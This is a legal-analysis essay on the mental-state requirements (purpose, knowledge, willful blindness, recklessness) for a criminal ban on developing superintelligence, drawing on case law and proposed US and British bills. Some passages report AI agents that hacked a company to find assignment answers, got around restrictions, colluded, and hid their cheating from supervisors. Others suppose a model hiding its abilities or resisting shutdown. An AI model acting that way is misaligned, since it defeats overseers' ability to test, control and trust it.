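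In the English case *R v Pace and Rogers* (2014), undercover police officers sold metal to scrapyard workers and let them think it was stolen, although it was not. Suspicion would have been enough for the completed offense of dealing with criminal property. But the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions for attempt, because an attempt required intention as to every element of the offense, including that the property was criminal. A British prosecutor who charged an attempt to develop superintelligence would face the same rule.

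American states differ on whether attempt covers a developer that expects to create superintelligence but doesn't want to. Hawaii's statute accepts conduct "intended or known to cause" the result, so a developer that knew its training run would produce superintelligence could be guilty of attempt even if it dreaded that outcome. The model jury charge published by New Jersey Courts requires a defendant who has done everything needed to cause the result to have acted with the purpose of causing it. It leaves out the Model Penal Code's alternative, a belief that the conduct will cause the result, so the same developer would have a good defense.

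The Hawaii State Legislature's commentary explains that attempt law focuses on the defendant's disposition, as shown by conduct engaged in "with a purpose to commit a crime". This makes sense for a failed burglary, where the main reason to punish is that the burglar may try again. It is less convincing for superintelligence, because the reason to stop B's run is what it might produce, whatever B's disposition.

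No general federal statute criminalizes attempts, so a federal superintelligence offense would cover them only if Congress provided for it. The Supreme Court noted in *Braxton v. United States* (1991) that attempted murder requires an intent to kill, although murder itself does not. If the final law used the word "attempts", as the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office did, courts might well require an intent to build superintelligence when a project is unfinished, even though, according to Reason, the bill's penalties cover reckless conduct.

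Legislators can avoid the problem by making the crime complete at an earlier stage. Section 7(1) of the British draft does this by making it an offense to engage in certain activities, so a developer can commit the offense on the first day of a run. Prosecutors then do not need to charge an attempt, and can use the recklessness half of the offense against B. The drawback is that a developer that has already committed the full offense has less to gain by stopping. Under the Code, anyone who voluntarily and completely abandons the criminal purpose has a defense to attempt, so A would have a reason to cancel its run even after starting. The British draft would still give developers some reason to stop, because it would also punish each further day and let judges consider a developer's cooperation.

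### Making purpose easier to prove: biological weapons

Congress faced a similar problem with biological weapons, because the same germs can be used for an attack or for a vaccine. Section 175 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to knowingly develop, produce or possess a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon". The statute defines that phrase to include any purpose other than protection, genuine research or another peaceful use, so prosecutors don't need to prove a plan to attack anyone.

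In 2001 Congress added a second offense, with a maximum sentence of ten years, for people who knowingly possess an agent "of a type or in a quantity" that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify in the circumstances. The wording closely follows the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. For this offense, prosecutors can prove that a peaceful project would not have needed that strain or that much of the toxin, without having to prove what the possessor wanted.

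A superintelligence law could similarly ban training runs of a type or size that ordinary purposes do not justify. The limit on size would probably achieve little. A researcher studying an antidote needs only a certain amount of the toxin, so having a hundred times as much is suspicious. But more computing tends to make an AI model better at many things at once, so B could justify almost any run by saying that its customers want general capability, which would itself be a peaceful purpose.

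The limit on type looks more useful. The American sponsors want to ban systems with abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". A company that spent months training a model to avoid being switched off would struggle to explain this as work on a customer-service product. A safety researcher might train a small model the same way to study the behavior, and the words "in the circumstances" would allow a court to acquit that researcher.

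### Changing what the developer must intend: section 7 of the British draft

The ControlAI draft keeps a purpose requirement in section 7(1)(a) but changes what the purpose must concern. Section 7(2) counts work as "designed to facilitate" superintelligence if it is designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill or if it is work on a precursor accelerant, such as automated AI research. A prosecutor who proves that a company set out to make its model better at hacking has therefore proved that the company's work was designed to facilitate superintelligence. The company's opinion about superintelligence is irrelevant, so Developer C's sincere belief would not protect it.

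This could cover a lot of ordinary business. One precursor skill is the ability to obtain money or revenue independently, in amounts "sufficient to acquire infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources". A company that trains an AI agent to run an online shop with no human manager is trying to improve a very similar skill. A security firm might train an agent to break into its clients' networks and report the weak points, and such an agent could usually break into networks without permission too. An improvement is "material" if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase, so it need not be dramatic.

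B's ordinary training runs are harder to classify. If B wants its next model to be better at programming and expects it to be better at hacking too, the improvement in hacking is a side effect, like the death of the night guard. Section 7(2) keeps the distinction between aiming and foreseeing but makes foresight much easier to prove, because B can test whether each of its earlier models was a better hacker than the one before. If B was virtually certain of the improvement, a jury might be able to find intention under *Woollin*. The word "designed" counts against that finding, since it normally refers to an aim and the *Model Penal Code* equates it with "purposely".

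It is also unclear whose design matters. A technician might intentionally maintain the computers for a project that managers designed to improve a model's hacking ability, without sharing their aim. On a literal reading, he would have engaged in the forbidden activity. He could use the individual defense in section 22 only if he could not reasonably have known what the project was for.

Section 7(3) rules out three defenses to the intention offense. The first is that the work was "intended to produce benefits of any kind". Excluding this defense mostly restates ordinary law, since the poisoner could not defend himself by promising to give the inheritance to charity. In practice, it stops a trial from turning into an argument about benefits such as cancer research.

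Section 7(3) also rules out the defense that the developer followed a voluntary safety code. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office lists several promises of this kind, including OpenAI's statement that it would "halt further development" if it could not make its systems safe. A company could keep such a promise and still be guilty under section 7(1)(a).

The last excluded defense, that the forbidden work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes", matters most for B. If B ran a project to improve hacking inside a larger program on general capability, it could not rely on the innocent aim of the larger program. But if nobody at B designed any part of the work to improve a listed skill or automate research, the exclusion would not apply, and the prosecution would have to rely on recklessness.

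### The case for and against purpose

Both bills allow very long sentences, which are easiest to justify for people who wanted the forbidden result. Under the criminal law principle of "fair labeling," the name of an offense should accurately describe what the offender did. "Developing superintelligence" describes A accurately but is a poor description of a company that improved an AI shopkeeper. Section 7(2) of the British draft would convict that company of the same offense as A, with the same maximum fine, and its executives could face life in prison. The biological weapons statute handles this better, because the offense that is easier to prove has a different definition and a much shorter maximum sentence.

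A purpose requirement also leaves most research alone. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, responded to the American bill by arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. A ban that covered only developers aiming at superintelligence would answer much of this objection, because companies could still pursue those benefits in other ways. Researchers would not have to guess whether a 10% risk was too high, since they would know what they were trying to build.

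The main argument against requiring purpose is that a superintelligence would be equally dangerous whether or not anyone wanted it. The OpenAI agents that got around the company's restrictions also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for an assignment, Axios reports. OpenAI did not intend this. If superintelligence arrived similarly, as an unplanned result of work on something else, a law requiring purpose would not apply to anyone.

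The requirement would also be easy to evade. Developer A could stop announcing its goal, call its work general capability research and change nothing else. Its purpose would be the same, but prosecutors would lose their best evidence of it, and the public would know less about the company's goal.

For these reasons, purpose seems too narrow to be the only mental state for a ban on superintelligence itself. It would excuse a developer that read a written estimate of a serious risk and went ahead, provided the developer wanted something other than superintelligence.

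## Can a developer know that a training run will produce superintelligence?

If a ban required knowledge instead of purpose, the prosecution would have to prove only that Developer B knew its run would produce superintelligence. B could no longer defend itself by saying that it just wanted a better product. But B doesn't know this before the run, since it puts the chance at 10%, and hardly any developer could know it under the definitions in the September bills. Knowledge gets easier to prove once the model exists and somebody has tested it.

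### Future results and existing facts

Under the *Model Penal Code*, knowing that a result will occur requires practical certainty. Knowing that a fact exists requires only awareness of a high probability, under section 2.02(7), unless the person actually believes the opposite. Superintelligence is a future result when a developer starts a training run and an existing fact once the run has finished, so the standard drops at that point. Suppose a company's staff put the chance of superintelligence at 80%, and the company trains the model and stores it without testing it, so the estimate doesn't change. Before the run, the company does not know that it will create a superintelligence, because 80% is not practical certainty. After the run, if the model is in fact superintelligent, the company probably does know this under the Code.

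Under the exception for actual belief, an executive who has read the 80% estimate but is convinced that his staff are wrong does not know that the run will produce superintelligence, however poor his reasons are. Jurors need not believe him, though, and the estimate would be good evidence that he is lying.

Developer A would be guilty under a knowledge requirement even if it thought its chances of success were poor, because the Code treats proof of purpose as enough wherever a crime requires knowledge. A federal statute that said only "knowingly" would leave courts to decide whether to borrow that rule.

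### How well developers can predict a model's abilities

A prosecutor might show jurors an executive's public forecast that superintelligence was coming. The defense could reply that people who need investors have a reason to sound confident, and that a forecast about the whole industry is weak evidence about one training run.

A developer about to start a run has better evidence than that, because it has chosen the design and the data and can train small versions first. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's score on a set of coding problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025), Xu, Chen and colleagues grouped test questions by how success rates changed as models grew, extrapolated the groups that behaved predictably, and estimated the overall score from those. For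 a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), their average error across eight tests was under two percentage points.

Some abilities are harder to foresee. OpenAI reported that its models got worse at one task, judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, as they grew larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The overall rate of progress can also change. According to Reason, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. A developer that relied on the older rate would have underestimated the recent progress.

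A developer could accurately predict its next model's test scores and still not know whether the model will meet the legal definition of superintelligence. No existing test measures whether a system beats people in "most domains or tasks", and it is hard to imagine a test of whether a system could disable the British armed forces.

With a better definition, a developer could know before a run that it would produce superintelligence. Suppose regulations listed 100 kinds of work and defined superintelligence as outperforming skilled professionals at more than 50 of them. If a developer's last model did so at 48, and small-scale experiments predicted 60 for the next one with an error of three or four, the developer could be practically certain that the next model would qualify. If the experiments predicted 52, the threshold would fall within the error and the developer could not be practically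 certain.

### What prosecutors could prove at each stage

After the run, the developer's own tests are the main evidence. If they show the model outperforming experts in many fields, an executive who has read the results is aware of a high probability that it is superintelligent. But tests can mislead. Axios reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and told one another that they were violating what their supervisors had asked. A more capable system might also hide its abilities, and its developer would then have reassuring results and not know that the system was superintelligent.

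Deployment produces more evidence, since users may notice abilities that the tests missed. Developer D, whose tests gave no warning, commits no crime of knowledge when it trains or first releases the model. But if D then reads user reports that the system is outperforming people at nearly everything, and keeps the system running, D is knowingly operating a superintelligence from that day on.

A ban on possession would need to give D time to report the system and hand it over, because D cannot stop possessing the model the moment it learns what it has. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, the new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which suggests that D could report to that agency.

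Precursor abilities are much easier to know about in advance than superintelligence. If each of a developer's last three models could break into computers, the developer can be practically certain that a larger model trained the same way will also be able to.

| Stage | Knowledge of superintelligence | Knowledge of a listed ability, such as hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Almost impossible to prove under the current definitions | Often provable, if earlier models had the ability |
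| After testing | Provable if the tests are broad and the results clear | Usually provable |
| After deployment | Provable if users' reports fill the gaps in the tests | Usually provable |

The table covers what one decision-maker knows. In a large company, a researcher may have seen the results while someone else approved the release, and courts disagree about whether prosecutors can combine what the two knew.

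### Developers who avoid finding out

Developer C believes that its methods cannot produce superintelligence but has never tested this belief. A prosecutor might argue that C chose not to know, which courts call willful blindness. The leading modern statement of the doctrine is in Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court patent case.

SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a fryer whose outside stayed cool. A Hong Kong company called Pentalpha bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where they carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell its version in the United States, but did not tell him it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a favorable opinion. When SEB sued, Pentalpha said it had not known about the patent.

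In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), eight justices held that the evidence was enough for a jury to find willful blindness, which counts as knowledge. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The defendant had copied a deep fryer without telling the lawyer it hired to check for patent infringement, and Alito could think of no reason for withholding this except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

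The justices also rejected the lower court's looser test, which had treated "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk" as a form of knowledge. Alito wrote that a person who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk is reckless, while a willfully blind person "can almost be said to have actually known".

C does not meet this test. It doesn't believe superintelligence is probable, and not evaluating a model is different from taking steps to avoid the answer. The case changes if C's engineers report that a half-trained model is solving problems nobody expected it to, and the executive cancels the planned evaluations, orders the staff to stop writing estimates, and asks an outside expert for a reassuring opinion without showing the expert the results. That looks a lot like what Pentalpha did. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the executive thought superintelligence was highly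 probable, not just possible.

Even then, prosecutors probably could not use the doctrine to prove that C knew before the run what it would produce. Both the Code and Alito's opinion refer to a high probability that a fact exists, and C cannot deliberately avoid learning a fact that does not exist yet. The doctrine fits better if C finishes the model, suspects that it is superintelligent and releases it without testing it.

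*Global-Tech* was a civil case, so it is a little uncertain how far it applies in criminal trials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), its test could apply to all federal crimes that require knowledge. Nearly every federal appeals court had already accepted some version of the doctrine. But Justice Anthony Kennedy, who had opposed it as an appeals judge in *Jewell*, dissented again, pointing out that the Court was apparently endorsing a rule for criminal cases without hearing from criminal defense lawyers.

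Kennedy objected mainly that willful blindness is not knowledge, and that judges should not extend a statute to people who merely seem as blameworthy as those it covers. Someone can think it highly probable that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it does not. The Code's exception for actual belief would protect that person, but Alito's two requirements do not include that exception. Kennedy also thought the doctrine unnecessary, since a jury can often infer actual knowledge from someone's efforts to avoid the evidence. Congress could answer the objection to judges extending a statute by writing willful blindness into a superintelligence statute.

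### Why a knowledge requirement can discourage testing

Suppose a developer suspects its finished model might be superintelligent but doesn't think it highly probable. Reassuring test results would not improve its legal position, because it already lacks the knowledge that the crime requires. Alarming results would give it that knowledge, and it would then have to stop or become a criminal. A company that cared only about avoiding conviction would therefore skip the tests, and its lawyers would tell the staff not to write down estimates like B's.

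Companies would probably not stop testing altogether, because they have other reasons to test, such as finding out what they can sell. But they could test for useful skills and not for dangerous ones. The doctrine of willful blindness does little to prevent this, because it applies only to developers who already think it highly probable that the fact that would make their conduct an offense is true.

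Some developers also have decent reasons not to run a particular test. Finding out whether a model can design a new pathogen, for example, might mean getting it to design one. A developer that refused would have taken a deliberate action to avoid learning a fact, and Alito's test has no exception for good motives. Kennedy, however, suggested that a person's reasons for staying ignorant might matter. He questioned whether a lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying on the witness stand is as blameworthy as one who knowingly presents the lie.

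The simplest remedy is to make testing a separate duty, as the British draft could do through the precautions in section 13. A developer that avoided the tests would then be breaking the law, whatever it knew about the model.

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, opposes the American bill and prefers a stricter remedy proposed by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Under Aguirre's rule, a developer could build a system more capable than today's only after demonstrating to an independent authority, "with high assurance", that it had enough alignment, control and oversight. A developer that had not tested would have no evidence to present, so it could not start. Knowledge would also be much easier for prosecutors to prove, since B would certainly know whether it had permission.

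### Why an atomic bomb is easier to recognize

The sponsors of the American bill compare its 20-year maximum sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The main federal offense, in section 2122 of title 42 of the US Code, makes it unlawful to "knowingly participate in the development of" an atomic weapon. Its penalty is heavier than the bill's, with a minimum of 25 years and a maximum of life.

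Knowledge works well as the mental state for atomic weapons offenses, partly because Congress defined an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose "principal purpose" is to be a weapon or to help develop one. People who build such a device nearly always know what it is for. A general-purpose AI model has no such principal purpose, since the same model might write advertisements, prove theorems and break into a bank's computers.

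The materials needed for a nuclear bomb also reveal that someone is building one. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong by a corporate lawyer who works on AI safety, cites the amounts that nuclear inspectors watch for, 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most things people can do.) Nobody collects that much plutonium by accident. Engineers can also calculate whether a given design will explode, and an inspector can recognize a finished bomb that has never been detonated. A superintelligent model, by contrast, would be a large file of numbers that looks like any other model until somebody runs it.

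If superintelligence requires enormous training runs, the computing power they use might alert developers to what they are building and help prosecutors prove that they knew, as a plutonium stockpile would. One commenter on the lawyer's post doubted that such runs would be necessary. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better at mathematics and coding. By the commenter's account, university researchers could add reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000 about four months after OpenAI announced its first such model. If superintelligence comes from a similarly cheap technique, its developers will have had no comparable warning, and prosecutors will have no comparable evidence to show the jury.

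The atomic weapons law leaves out some people who contribute. During the Second World War, thousands of workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee helped enrich uranium without knowing that it was for a bomb. Section 2122 would not have made them criminals, because they did not *knowingly* participate in developing a weapon. A similar offense for superintelligence would spare a technician who keeps a data center running without knowing what his employer is training.

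### Knowing the facts or knowing the law

Suppose B knows everything about its model's abilities but does not realize that the law calls such a model a superintelligence. This would usually not help B, since a mistake about the criminal law is generally no excuse. But Congress can define a crime to require that the defendant know something about the law, and courts sometimes find that it has done so.

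Frank Liparota co-owned a Chicago sandwich shop that had no permission to accept food stamps, and he bought some from an undercover agent for much less than their face value. The statute punished anyone who knowingly acquired or used food stamps in a way the law did not authorize. In *Liparota v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to prove Liparota knew his purchase was unauthorized. Without that requirement, Justice William Brennan wrote, the statute would cover much apparently innocent conduct. Someone who got food stamps in the mail by mistake and threw them away would have "possessed" and "transferred" them illegally.

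*Liparota* would matter most if a superintelligence law relied on permits, such as the charters in the American bill. If Congress made it a crime to "knowingly develop advanced AI in a manner not authorized by the Department", a court might well require proof that B knew it lacked authorization. This would be easy to prove against a large company, which would know whether it had a charter. Prosecutors would not have to show that B had read the regulations, since the Court said in *Liparota* that they could prove knowledge from the surrounding facts.

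For a ban on superintelligence as such, *McFadden v. United States* (2015) is a closer guide. Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", recreational drugs that were not on the federal list of controlled substances. A separate statute treats an unlisted drug like a listed one if its chemical structure and effects are substantially similar. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could prove the necessary knowledge by showing that the defendant knew he was dealing with some controlled substance, even if he did not know which. They could also prove it by showing that he knew the specific substance and the features that brought it under the statute, even if he had never heard of the statute.

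A prosecutor could use either route against an AI developer. If a regulator wrote to the developer saying that its new model was a prohibited superintelligence, the developer would know that the model was banned, whether or not it understood why. Without such a letter, the prosecutor would have to prove that the developer knew the features that made the model superintelligent. Evidence of concealment would help, as the Court said it does in drug cases. For example, the prosecutor could show that the developer split one training run among several data centers to keep each part under a reporting limit.

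The second route is harder to apply when the feature is a comparison. In McFadden's case, a jury had to decide how similar was "substantially" similar, and it is unclear whether a defendant who knew the chemistry but honestly thought the resemblance slight would have the required knowledge. The phrase "exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains" raises the same question on a larger scale. B might know every score its model has achieved and honestly deny that they amount to superintelligence.

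### Can a knowledge requirement rescue an unclear definition?

A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives the authorities no real standard for deciding whom to prosecute. The American definition of superintelligence is open to this challenge. Press accounts word it differently. Cappelletti describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", while Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office about systems that "surpass human intelligence". None of the versions makes clear which humans are meant. Today's best models already beat most people at many intellectual tasks, so some may arguably qualify now if the comparison is with the average adult. They are much further from qualifying if it is with the leading expert in each field.

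Prosecutors would reply that a knowledge requirement cures the vagueness, and the Supreme Court has given them some support. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged a village's rule that anyone selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs" needed a license. The Court upheld the rule, partly because a retailer who markets a pipe for use with drugs knows that he is doing so. It said that a mental state requirement may mitigate a law's vagueness, especially by ensuring that people have fair warning, and it repeated the point in *McFadden*.

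In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down as vague a Pennsylvania provision that imposed special duties on doctors performing abortions if the fetus was viable, or if there was "sufficient reason to believe" that it might be. The lack of any requirement that the doctor be at fault made the vagueness worse. The Court noted that doctors disagreed about what viability meant. Some equated it with one probability of survival, some with another, and some refused to give a number. AI researchers disagree about superintelligence in much the same way.

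A knowledge requirement makes the vague American definition fairer only if B must know that its model meets the definition. If B need only know the facts about its model, it still has no warning, because it cannot tell from those facts whether the model meets the definition. But under the stricter requirement, prosecutors will lose every case in which reasonable experts disagree, which narrows the ban to the obvious cases.

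A knowledge requirement also does little to prevent arbitrary enforcement. If five companies have similar models and all know what those models can do, a hostile administration could still prosecute only the one it disliked. *Hoffman Estates* is also a weak precedent here because the American bill threatens 20 years in prison. The village's rule regulated businesses and carried only fines, and the Court said it tolerates more vagueness in such laws.

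Reason also criticizes the bill's definition of precursors. If the six listed traits are only examples of what "could lead to" superintelligence, almost any improvement in an AI system might count, and a knowledge requirement would not help much, because nobody knows what could lead to superintelligence. If the list is complete, the bill is much clearer. Reason's other complaint is that, by the sponsors' own account, today's models already have some of the traits. That suggests people can recognize them. A ban on models that can hack into computers may be too broad, but it is not especially vague.

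Marcus calls the bill "naive about the complexities in benchmarking" and warns that it would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". He was responding to the announcement, before the full text was public, but the definition in the bill as introduced also depends on comparing machines with people. His preferred rule also uses unclear terms, since somebody has to decide what counts as "sufficient" alignment or a system "significantly below" the current frontier. But the independent authority would decide before the run, whereas under the American ban B might learn what the definition meant only from a jury.

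The lawyer's post makes the more basic criticism that a ban defined by an outcome, such as "whatever could lead to human extinction", cannot apply until the harm has happened, when nobody is left to enforce it. This is overstated, at least for the two 2026 bills, because they depend on what a system *can* do, and in principle an expert can assess that without letting the system do it. But in practice, a safe test of whether an AI could overthrow the government would be very hard to design, and without one it is hard to see how B could know the answer.

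The lawyer proposes banning measurable steps, as nuclear treaties do, and imposing strict liability for taking them. Examples include building a system that can copy itself, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. This precision would also make knowledge easier to prove, which weakens the argument that strict liability is essential. According to Congress Docket, another Senate bill, S. 2938, defines an "advanced" system by a training run of more than 10^26 operations, which a developer would almost certainly know about, but defines superintelligence less precisely, partly by "superhuman cognitive performance".

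TsviBT's *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, the 2024 post that the lawyer was answering, questions how much of a problem it is that nobody can define AGI exactly, since other laws use fuzzy terms all the time. The lawyer replies that society can absorb a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but not a mistake about superintelligence. Companies would also exploit any gap, much as multinationals legally avoid most of their taxes.

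Commenters also objected to this claim. One said that most proposed bans already use computing power or numbers of chips, and the lawyer conceded that the original claim was probably too broad. Another argued for starting with an overly broad definition and narrowing it as knowledge improves, since finding the perfect wording could take longer than building the system. That approach would suit a licensing scheme better than a criminal law, because a company covered by the broad definition could apply for a license, while an engineer convicted under it may already be in prison by the time Congress narrows it.

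Precise rules can also fail to prevent the harm they were written to prevent. One commenter cited the American ban on "assault weapons", which listed models and features in detail but left powerful hunting rifles legal and, in the commenter's view, did little to reduce gun deaths. The commenter preferred that the United States and China publish a long list of forbidden steps and also forbid any new way of building a superintelligence. Governments could use such an open-ended rule to warn each other, but an American court would probably not let a prosecutor use it against an engineer.

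## Is recklessness the right level for developers who pursue general capability?

Recklessness fits Developer B better than purpose or knowledge does. B does not want superintelligence and cannot know that its next run will produce it, but its executive read an estimate that put the chance at 10% and went ahead, which a jury could well call reckless. But jurors would also have to decide whether the risk was justified, and B could point to cures for diseases, competition with China and the claim that somebody else would have done it anyway. The British draft avoids part of this problem, though its definition of recklessness also covers developers who never noticed the risk.

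### Did the developer see the risk?

On the last day of the 1997 ski season at Vail, a lift operator and former ski racer named Nathan Hall skied straight down a bumpy slope, flew off a knoll and killed a man below him. A county court dismissed a charge of reckless manslaughter, and a district court upheld the dismissal. The Colorado Supreme Court sent the case to trial in *People v. Hall* (2000). It said that jurors may use a defendant's training and experience, or what a reasonable person with his background would have understood, to infer that he saw a risk. Hall's coach, for example, had taught him to ski under control. But jurors who believe that a defendant did not see the risk cannot find him reckless, however obvious it was.

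Awareness is easy to prove against B, because its executive read the estimate. He might testify that he thought his staff were wrong, but that would help him less than it would under a knowledge requirement. *Beyond Belief*, a law article on mistaken beliefs, argues that courts should consider how confident a person was in a belief, not only whether the belief was reasonable. An executive who was 95% sure that the run would not produce superintelligence still thought there was a 5% chance that it would.

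Developer C would argue that the risk never seriously occurred to it. Jurors might doubt that leading researchers had never worried about the risk, just as they might doubt that a ski racer did not know the dangers of high speed, but if they believe C, they have to acquit.

Courts disagree about whether people who see a risk but think it tiny are reckless. Simons describes a New York defendant who believed he had the power to stop a person's heartbeat and then stab him harmlessly. He put three knives and a hatchet into the victim's chest, and the state's highest court held that the jury should have had the option of convicting him of negligent homicide instead of reckless manslaughter. An Arizona court similarly found no awareness of risk in a youth who thought he was skilled enough to ride a shopping cart on two wheels through a busy parking lot. But a Texas court upheld a conviction for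 reckless manslaughter after a contest between a knife and a loaded gun, apparently without considering whether the defendant thought the danger was minimal. A developer that is extremely confident in its safety methods could expect different results in these states.

A recklessness standard gives companies better reasons to test than a knowledge standard does. A developer that already sees a substantial risk has the mental state the crime requires, so reassuring test results can only help it. But a company that has never thought about superintelligence still has a legal reason not to start thinking about it.

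### What public warnings prove

In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science, the field of making AI systems do what people intend, wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans". Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) reports that he put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported that a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. Within days the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic also issued warnings, which revived the debate over whether advanced AI could escape human control, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

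Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, put the chance of annihilation at 20% earlier that year. Researchers tend to give lower figures. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2023 survey asked thousands of them about the chance of human extinction or something similar, and the median answer was 5% on three versions of the question and 10% on the fourth.

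Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone presumably thinks a dangerous superintelligence is at least that likely. But these figures cover the whole industry over many years, and the crime would concern one training run. If the 10% were spread evenly over fifty large runs, each run would have about a 0.2% chance. The statements would make it hard for the speakers to claim, as C does, that they never considered the risk, but they do not show that anybody saw a substantial risk in a particular run, as B's internal estimate does.

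The value of a statement as evidence also depends on who made it. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, prosecutors can use an employee's statement about his own area of work against the company, but it is weak evidence of what the chief executive believed. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind themselves signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so it is better evidence against them as individuals.

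Shendruk objects that no data support estimates of this kind, and defense lawyers would surely say the same. The objection does little to disprove awareness, because an executive who sincerely believes there is a 25% chance of disaster is aware of a risk even if his number is a guess. But prosecutors would also have to convince the jury that the risk really was substantial, and a guess is poor evidence of that.

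Using public warnings to prove guilt could also discourage executives from giving them. Legislators could avoid this by barring prosecutors from that use. Federal evidence law already has a similar rule, which bars plaintiffs from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove that the defendant was at fault.

### Is 10% a substantial risk?

The district court in Hall's case had upheld the dismissal because skiing too fast was not "at least more likely than not" to kill somebody. The Colorado Supreme Court rejected that test and held that courts must consider both the likelihood of the harm and its size. Its example was a person who points a revolver with one bullet at someone's head and pulls the trigger. The risk of death is substantial although the chance is no greater than one in six. A high probability of a trivial harm probably does not count. Kagan made a similar point about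 probability in *Borden*, writing that the risk "need not come anywhere close to a likelihood".

The best-known revolver case, *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), is weaker support than it seems because the risk was high. A 17-year-old played "Russian poker" with a 13-year-old friend and killed him. He had loaded one chamber, but he pulled the trigger three times, and the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania put the danger at "at least sixty per cent" when it upheld his conviction for second-degree murder. The case does show that trusting in a trick is no excuse, since Malone had loaded the chamber next to the firing position and said he did not expect the gun to go off.

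B's 10% is lower than one in six, so the size of the harm would matter. Simons finds two ways to read "substantial". The threshold may be fixed, say at 5%, for every kind of harm, or it may vary with the harm, so that a 1% risk of death is substantial while a risk of injury has to reach 10%. A footnote in the Code's commentary supports the second reading, since it suggests that smaller risks might be enough where there is "no pretense of any justification" for taking them.

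B's risk of creating superintelligence counts as substantial on either reading, assuming that jurors regard superintelligence as a grave harm. The two readings can give different results if the legislature defines the crime in terms of human extinction instead. Suppose that a superintelligence, once built, would have a 10% chance of killing everyone. B's run then carries a 1% risk of extinction, which falls below a 5% threshold. But a 1% risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a court using the sliding version would be very unlikely to call that insubstantial.

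English law does not require the risk to be substantial unless a statute says so. If a developer was aware of a one-in-a-thousand risk, an English court would ask only whether taking it was unreasonable. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix*, Australian federal law is closer to the Model Penal Code because the accused must be aware of a "substantial" risk.

### Was the risk justified?

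The Colorado court borrowed an example from the Code's drafters, in which a surgeon performs an operation that has a 75% chance of killing a patient who will certainly die without it. The risk is very substantial, but the surgeon is not reckless because the operation's purpose justifies it. Simons reads the commentary as requiring awareness only that the risk is substantial, not that it is unjustified. An executive who sincerely believed he was acting for the good of humanity could therefore still be reckless if jurors found the risk unjustified.

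B would probably start with medicine. Cancer alone kills about ten million people a year, and a model that brought a cure forward by one year might save millions of them. But the surgeon comparison is imperfect, because the surgeon's patient takes the risk for his own benefit and has usually agreed to it, while the people B endangers have not agreed. B would also have to show that it needed this run, with its 10% risk, to get the benefit. If a narrower model trained on biological data could find the same cures, taking the risk would have gained very little.

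Even then, the weighing depends on figures that nobody can prove. Using the rough numbers above, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, far more than cancer causes in a year. Someone who puts the chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone at 0.1% instead of 10% would expect 800,000 deaths, and B's run starts to look worth the risk. Jurors would have to choose between experts whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

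Claims about national rivalry are harder to test in court, because the evidence about Chinese laboratories may be secret or speculative. The prosecution's best answer is that a legislature that bans superintelligence has already decided that competition does not justify building it. Under section 3.02 of the Code, a defendant loses the lesser-evil defense if the legislature plainly meant to exclude it. But recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk, so it is not clear that a ban stops a defendant from arguing that rivalry justified the risk unless the statute says so.

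B's remaining argument, that others would have built superintelligence anyway, has some merit. If rivals' projects together have a 30% chance of producing superintelligence this year, and B's run has an independent 10% chance, B raises the overall chance to 37%, an increase of seven percentage points rather than ten. The more likely the rivals are to succeed, the less B adds, and if they were certain to succeed, B would change only who gets there first.

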